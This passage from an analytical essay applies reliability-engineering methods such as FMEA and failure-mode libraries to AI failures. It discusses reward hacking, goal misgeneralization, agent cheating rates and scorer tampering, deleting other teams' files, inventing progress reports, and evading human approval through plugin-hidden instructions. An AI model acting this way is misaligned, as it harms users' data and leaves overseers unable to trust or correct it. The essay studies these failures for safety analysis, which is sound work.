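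Most of these descriptions are compatible once it is clear which item each one describes. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for comparing training methods on racing games, so an analyst could record the episode at three levels.

| Column | Item: choice of reward | Item: trained agent | Item: racing benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Give the most reward for finishing the race quickly | Finish the race quickly | Measure how well a training method works on races |
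| Cause | The team assumes that the game's score reflects progress | Circling earns more than finishing | The boat circles for points |
| Failure mode | Circling earns more than finishing | The boat circles for points | An agent that does not finish gets a high score |
| Effect | The boat circles for points | An agent that does not finish gets a high score | The team may overrate the training method |

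"The boat circles for points" is an effect in the process FMEA of the reward, a failure mode in the FMEA of the agent, and a cause in the FMEA of the benchmark. Worksheets are usually linked this way, which is legitimate as long as the analyst states the item being analyzed each time, but the term "specification gaming" does not identify that item.

The middle entry also depends on a function that OpenAI never built into the training. If the analyst writes "get the highest score" as the function instead of "finish the race quickly", the agent has not failed. A selected-effect account of function would favour "get the highest score", since training rewarded points.

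CoinRun also has a failure at each of the three levels. The training levels always put the coin in the same place, the agent runs past the coin, and any test that keeps the coin at the end fails to reveal this. In the agent's row of the worksheet, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization look alike, because in both cases a capable agent does something other than its task. They differ in cause, so each name combines a cause with a failure mode, as if engineers had a single word for relay contacts welded shut by a current surge. The combined names are useful for choosing a remedy, since better rewards would have helped the boat and more varied levels helped the CoinRun agent, but an analyst has to separate the cause from the failure mode before filling in a worksheet.

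Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization both fit Burton's idea of a functional insufficiency quite well. In specification gaming the inadequacy lies in the specification, and in goal misgeneralization it lies in the performance. Goal misgeneralization also needs a triggering condition, such as a coin in a new place. This condition affects the detection column, because watching the CoinRun agent on its training levels would not have revealed its mistake, whereas anyone who watched the boat during training could have seen it circling.

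### What a collection of cases can show

Each case on Krakovna's list proves that a certain kind of failure can happen. The variety of cases also matters, because a designer's promise to close any one loophole is less convincing after 60 different ones.

The list cannot show how often such failures happen, because nobody submits the runs in which an agent did as intended. Suppose one laboratory trains 10,000 agents to play games and another trains 100 to control robots, and each sees five failures and submits them all. The list would then contain equal numbers of game and robot failures, although the robots failed a hundred times as often. An analyst could not calculate the failure mode ratio, α, from the entries, since their proportions depend on what people notice and choose to submit.

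Controlled experiments provide rates, but only for their own conditions. Khalifa and colleagues used one puzzle and one training recipe and got rates from near zero to over 96 per cent, depending on the model. Many of the best-known cases of goal misgeneralization also come from experiments designed to produce it. Shah and colleagues say that such examples reveal little about how likely the failure is in practice. They suggest taking features that never changed during training, varying them in tests, and counting how many lead to a wrong goal. That would give a proper rate, at least for the features that somebody thought to vary. There are endless others, and their own examples include the absence of a pandemic and of a major war.

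A collection is also likely to miss the failures that are hardest to see, because when gaming deceives evaluators, the score is high and they have little reason to investigate. A burning boat going round in circles is conspicuous, but the simulated hand is on the list only because somebody realised it was not holding the ball.

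## Whether a failure-mode library can replace a parts list

Reliability engineers also collect failures that others have reported, but analysts can use their collections in calculations. If AI researchers could build a similar library for language models, a developer might not need to know what the network's parts are.

### What an engineer's library contains

The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode/Mechanism Distributions* (1991) lists failures by type of part, giving three failure modes for relays, for example. Analysts were meant to combine it with separate predictions of how often each part fails. A later handbook in the series, Quanterion's *Failure Mode/Mechanism Distributions 2016* (2015), added more than 990,000 records to the previous edition's 98,000.

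Its sample entry covers actuators, which turn a control signal into movement. The counts below total 33 failures, and Quanterion reconstructed some of those counts from percentages.

| Reported failure | Count | Share of all failures | Share after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes position without a command | 7 | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| Worn | 3 | 9.1% | 18.8% |
| Aged or deteriorated | 2 | 6.1% | 12.5% |
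| Cable failure | 2 | 6.1% | 12.5% |
| Ripped boot | 2 | 6.1% | 12.5% |
| Five other kinds, one failure each | 5 | 15.0% | Excluded |
| Unknown | 6 | 18.2% | Excluded |
| Induced, for example by misuse | 4 | 12.1% | Excluded |
| Poor workmanship | 2 | 6.1% | Excluded |

The last column sums to one, apart from rounding, so an analyst can use its values as the failure mode ratio, α. The failure rate comes from a companion volume, Quanterion's *NPRD-2016* (2015). If an actuator fails 5 times per million hours, it moves without a command 0.438 × 5 = 2.19 times per million hours. A fleet whose actuators run for 2 million hours a year would average about four such movements a year.

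These figures are less reliable than they look because the handbook mixes failure modes with mechanisms, as Quanterion admits. It defines a failure mode as the observable consequence of a failure and a mechanism as the physical process behind it, which makes "worn" a mechanism. Removing "worn" and "aged" raises the share for uncommanded movement from 44 per cent to 64 per cent (7 ÷ 11). An analyst can at least make this correction, because the entry gives counts and all of them concern actuators.

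### Lists of AI failures

Microsoft's 2019 list of machine-learning failures contains 11 kinds of attack and 6 unintended failures. On the System Safety mailing list, Pai objected that many entries were failures of a machine-learning component, while others were failures in the steps used to develop it, which could cause the component to fail. "Incomplete testing" belongs to the second group, because testing too little does not in itself make the model do anything wrong. Quanterion admits to the same confusion, but Microsoft's list has no counts from which to recalculate, and its entries apply to machine-learning systems in general.

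The attacks raise a separate problem with rates. Ladkin argued later in the same discussion that security risk has no well-defined, measurable probability. An attack can become common overnight because somebody has published a method for it, whereas publishing a way to weld a relay's contacts doesn't make them weld more often.

In 2025 Microsoft published a second taxonomy, for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presented it as a first iteration. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reported that a year of attacks by the company's own testers had confirmed some of the taxonomy's predictions and falsified others. The update added seven categories.

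Some additions reflect changes in the systems. For instance, agents had begun to install plugins from public registries, and an attacker can hide instructions in a plugin's description. Other additions are finer distinctions, such as separating an attack that redirects an agent's goal from one that takes over the agent completely. An engineer's library also grows when manufacturers invent new parts, so growth alone doesn't show that a library is bad. But Microsoft gives frequencies only in words, such as the "very high frequency" with which its testers got around human approval, for example by wearing people down with requests. Even a number would describe skilled attackers, not ordinary use. Microsoft calls the taxonomy a tool for thinking about threats and "not a compliance checklist".

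The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is closer to a handbook because it draws on a defined set of records. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes it, MAST organises 1,642 run records from seven software frameworks into 14 failure modes. The modes form three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* matches these groups to the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for judging a task complete. Designers choose all three, so an analyst could enter them in the item column and use MAST to suggest how they fail.

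Three people independently labelled 15 traces and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. A language model then labelled the full set, so human agreement was measured on fewer than 1% of the traces.

The largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks (Slattery, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts them into 24 subdomains, from privacy breaches to the decline of job quality. Many of these are consequences for society that no single product causes. The description of one subdomain lists reward hacking and goal misgeneralization as ways people might introduce misaligned behaviour during development, which makes them causes there rather than failure modes.

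The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reported nine new frameworks and about 200 new risk categories. Each new framework added about 22 categories on average, close to the average of 23 for the whole collection, so there is no sign of a slowdown. But some of the new entries are probably familiar risks under different names, because the repository records what each framework lists.

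### How many new failures fit the old categories

A better test of coverage is to have people describe failures in their own words and see how many descriptions match an entry in the library. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a taxonomy of failures this way, for teams of language models that discuss a problem before answering. Of the errors people identified, 93.4 per cent matched one of the taxonomy's specific labels and 98.1 per cent matched one of its broader categories. When people labelled errors using the taxonomy, their labels overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.73 for specific labels and 0.82 for broader categories.

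This is a good result, but coverage can drop when the type of system changes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep some information private. Some of their failures had no counterpart in MAST, whose traces came from agents sharing a workspace. Three of MAST's modes, including loss of conversation history, could not arise because each agent kept its own record. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two of three case studies fitted MAST. The third, in which agents seeking consensus drifted towards a midpoint, did not fit cleanly under any single entry.

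Even a library that covers every failure is of limited use if analysts classify the same failure differently. *MAESTRO* (2026) used several language models to judge why teams of agents had failed. Their judgments about specific causes differed even when they were given the same inputs and definitions.

User reports fit into categories less neatly than failures in research systems do. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into categories. The second most common label is "other misalignment", on 1,555 reports (43.1 per cent). Some of these may also have a more specific label, because one report can have several. The published labels add up to 4,902, of which 3,347 are more specific than "other". If every report has at least one published label, then at least 3,607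 − 3,347 = 260 reports have only "other", so between 7 and 43 per cent of reports fit no specific category.

Because the labels overlap, the shares sum to 136 per cent, so they also cannot be used as values of α. Like Krakovna's list, the collection leaves out uneventful runs, so it has no equivalent of operating hours.

Statisticians have a rough way to estimate what a library is missing, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's:

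chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ failures recorded

If 200 recorded failures include 12 kinds that occurred only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 6 per cent. This estimate assumes that the next failure comes from the same systems, under the same conditions, as the first 200. It also gives every failure equal weight, so a library could cover 99.9 per cent of failures by count and still omit a rare, severe one.

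### What a cheating rate is relative to

Controlled tests record the total number of runs, which collections of incidents lack, so they can give failure rates. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The differences are far too large to be noise, but individual figures are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8.

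These rates depend on Gray Swan's scenarios. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4 per cent, and so does a model that cheats in 4 per cent of runs in every scenario. A company that used the first model only for the task it cheats on would see it cheat every time.

To fill in the occurrence column, an analyst also needs to know how often real work offers an opportunity to cheat:

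cheating per task = share of tasks with an opportunity × cheating per opportunity

Suppose a company's agents do 100,000 tasks a day, one task in 200 offers such an opportunity to cheat, and agents take it as often as they did in the test. The company would then see about 4 cases a day with GPT-6.2 Astra, 20 with Claude Opus 5.5 and 314 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The ranking is useful even if the one-in-200 rate is a guess, but the daily counts are only as accurate as that guess. A developer could measure the rate by sampling its own agents' work.

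The choice of denominator alone can change a rate considerably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every run for cheating. Under ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5 per cent of runs on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Passes obtained by cheating therefore made up 15.4 per cent of all runs, or 37.1 per cent of passes. Earlier audits of a similar benchmark had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of all logs and 3.4 per cent of successful ones, though they covered different models and used different search methods.

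Failure rates also depend on instructions. Kouremetis reports that the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent when the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, though four models cheated more. The item with a failure rate is therefore a model together with its prompt.

Definitions also differ between testers. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or breaks an explicit rule. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model that checks the runs may miss some cases. An analyst would at least have to go back to the individual runs before combining the two sets of figures the way Quanterion combines repair records.

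Agents copy each other, which is the hardest problem for the occurrence column. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated while the team's shared record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

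Each agent that cheats makes the environment worse for the next one, whereas vibration and heat do not increase each time a relay fails. A fixed multiplier for the environment, like the one the Department of Defense applies to a part's failure rate, would therefore miss this effect. The single-failure rule would be especially misleading here. An analyst could use 33 per cent for the first agent in a team, but would need a model of how cheating spreads to estimate the rate for the others.

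### A worksheet whose item is the whole model

These libraries are probably most useful in a functional FMEA, where the item is the whole model with its tools and each row is something the developer requires it to do. The analyst applies guide words to each requirement, then checks the libraries for any failures missed in that step.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, could supply the functions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) provides failures to test them against. Sheahan had language models find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and work out what the assistant might have done wrong, without giving them a list of failures. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec.

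Three of Sheahan's cases fill the rows below. The causes and controls are suggestions.

| Column | Deleting data | Reporting progress | Giving facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Delete only what the user wants deleted | Report truthfully on the state of the work | Give current facts and make any uncertainty clear |
| Guide word | Exceeding | Incorrect | Delayed |
| Library prompt | "Destructive actions" (Reward Hacking in the Wild) | "Deception" (METR's catalogue of agent incidents) | "False or misleading information" (MIT AI Risk Initiative) |
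| Failure mode | Writes a spreadsheet macro that deletes whole rows, not just certain cells | Promises to work in the background, which it can't do, and invents progress | Describes a different earthquake from the one the user felt, and insists on it |
| Possible cause | The request is ambiguous and the model does not ask | Nothing tells the model that its work stops between messages | The model relies on out-of-date sources |
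| Effect | The user loses data | The user waits for hours for nothing | The user gets wrong information after a strong earthquake |
| Detection | Only after the user runs the macro | Compare the promise with a log of running jobs | Compare the source's date with the time of the event |
| Control | Ask first, or work on a copy | Block promises of later delivery when no job is running | Ask for the time and place, and search again |

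The guide words also produce failures that nobody has reported. For the first row, "no function" suggests a model that leaves confidential records in place after the user asks it to delete them, and "intermittent" suggests one that asks for confirmation nine times and skips the tenth. The libraries add failures that a guide word probably wouldn't prompt. One of Microsoft's new categories is an attack in which text from early in a session influences the agent's later decisions. For the deletion row, that text might be a document stating that the user has already approved the deletion.

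This worksheet does well on several of the five requirements. Two analysts can agree on what the item is, somebody has stated its functions in advance, and a test can show what happens when it fails to perform them. The rows also still apply after retraining, since the next model must delete only the right data too. But the functions need more detail. Under the Model Spec, a model should ask clarifying questions "when appropriate", and an analyst can't count failures until somebody decides which deletions require a question.

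### Failures that belong in two rows

Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The deletion belongs in the first row and the missing report in the second. Gray Swan counts the whole episode as one case of reward hacking, so an analyst might be tempted to add a third row under that name.

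Such overlaps seem to be common. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception. If each of those 25 went into two rows and the other 19 into one, the worksheet would show 69 failures for 44 incidents. The formal model of Luttermann and colleagues prevents this double counting by assigning every failure to exactly one function. An analyst of a language model can reduce the problem by numbering the incidents and listing each number in every row that applies, then counting each number only once when calculating the risk for the whole system.

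Duplicate rows can also make one weakness look like several. A model's tendency to make its work look successful may lead it to hide a deletion, report false progress and defend a wrong answer. The worksheet would list three failures and a control for each, but it wouldn't show that better training might remove all the failures.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with such interactions by using control actions as its units. For the shared store, one control action would be "approve a deletion". The analyst asks what happens if the approval is wrong, missing, too early, too late or in force for too long. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three kinds of AI system, including generative models built on transformers, and found that its main steps needed only a few adaptations. STPA can reveal accidents in which every component works as designed.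 But the analyst gets the control actions from a diagram of who controls what, and the inside of a trained model has no such diagram.

### Whether anyone could call the worksheet complete

A deletion can go wrong by removing too much, too little or the wrong thing, or by happening at the wrong time, so a few guide words give a complete list of failures for that function. It is harder to show that none of these failures will happen. An engineer can list the physical reasons a relay might fail to open, such as welded contacts or a weak spring, and inspect each one. A model might delete too much because of an ambiguous word, a misleading file name, a planted document or a habit from training, and the analyst cannot know when that list is complete.

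The list of functions can also have gaps. In another of Sheahan's cases, the assistant polished a message begging someone for a gift card, which may have been part of a scam. Sheahan thinks this probably did not violate the Model Spec, so a worksheet based on the Spec might have had no row for it. The search found the case only because the user seemed distressed, and would have missed it if the user had been pleased with the message.

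A defender of the functional worksheet can reply that ordinary FMEA is incomplete too, since it omits most combinations of failures and takes the specification for granted. In its handbook, Quanterion limits each normalised list to seven failure modes, because it considers more impractical in an analysis, and puts the rest under "other". Repairers could not say what had gone wrong in 6 of the 33 actuator failures. Engineers still use FMEA, and it prevents accidents.

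This is a good reason to write the worksheet. A developer who had written the deletion row before release might well have made the model ask about whole rows, and the lack of a complete list would not have justified leaving that row out. The reply is less useful for a safety case, which needs grounds for believing the list is complete. An actuator that fails for an unknown reason still has a row in its worksheet, so the failure counts towards the actuator's failure rate, but when a language model fails at something nobody thought to require of it, the failure has no row and isn't included in any rate.
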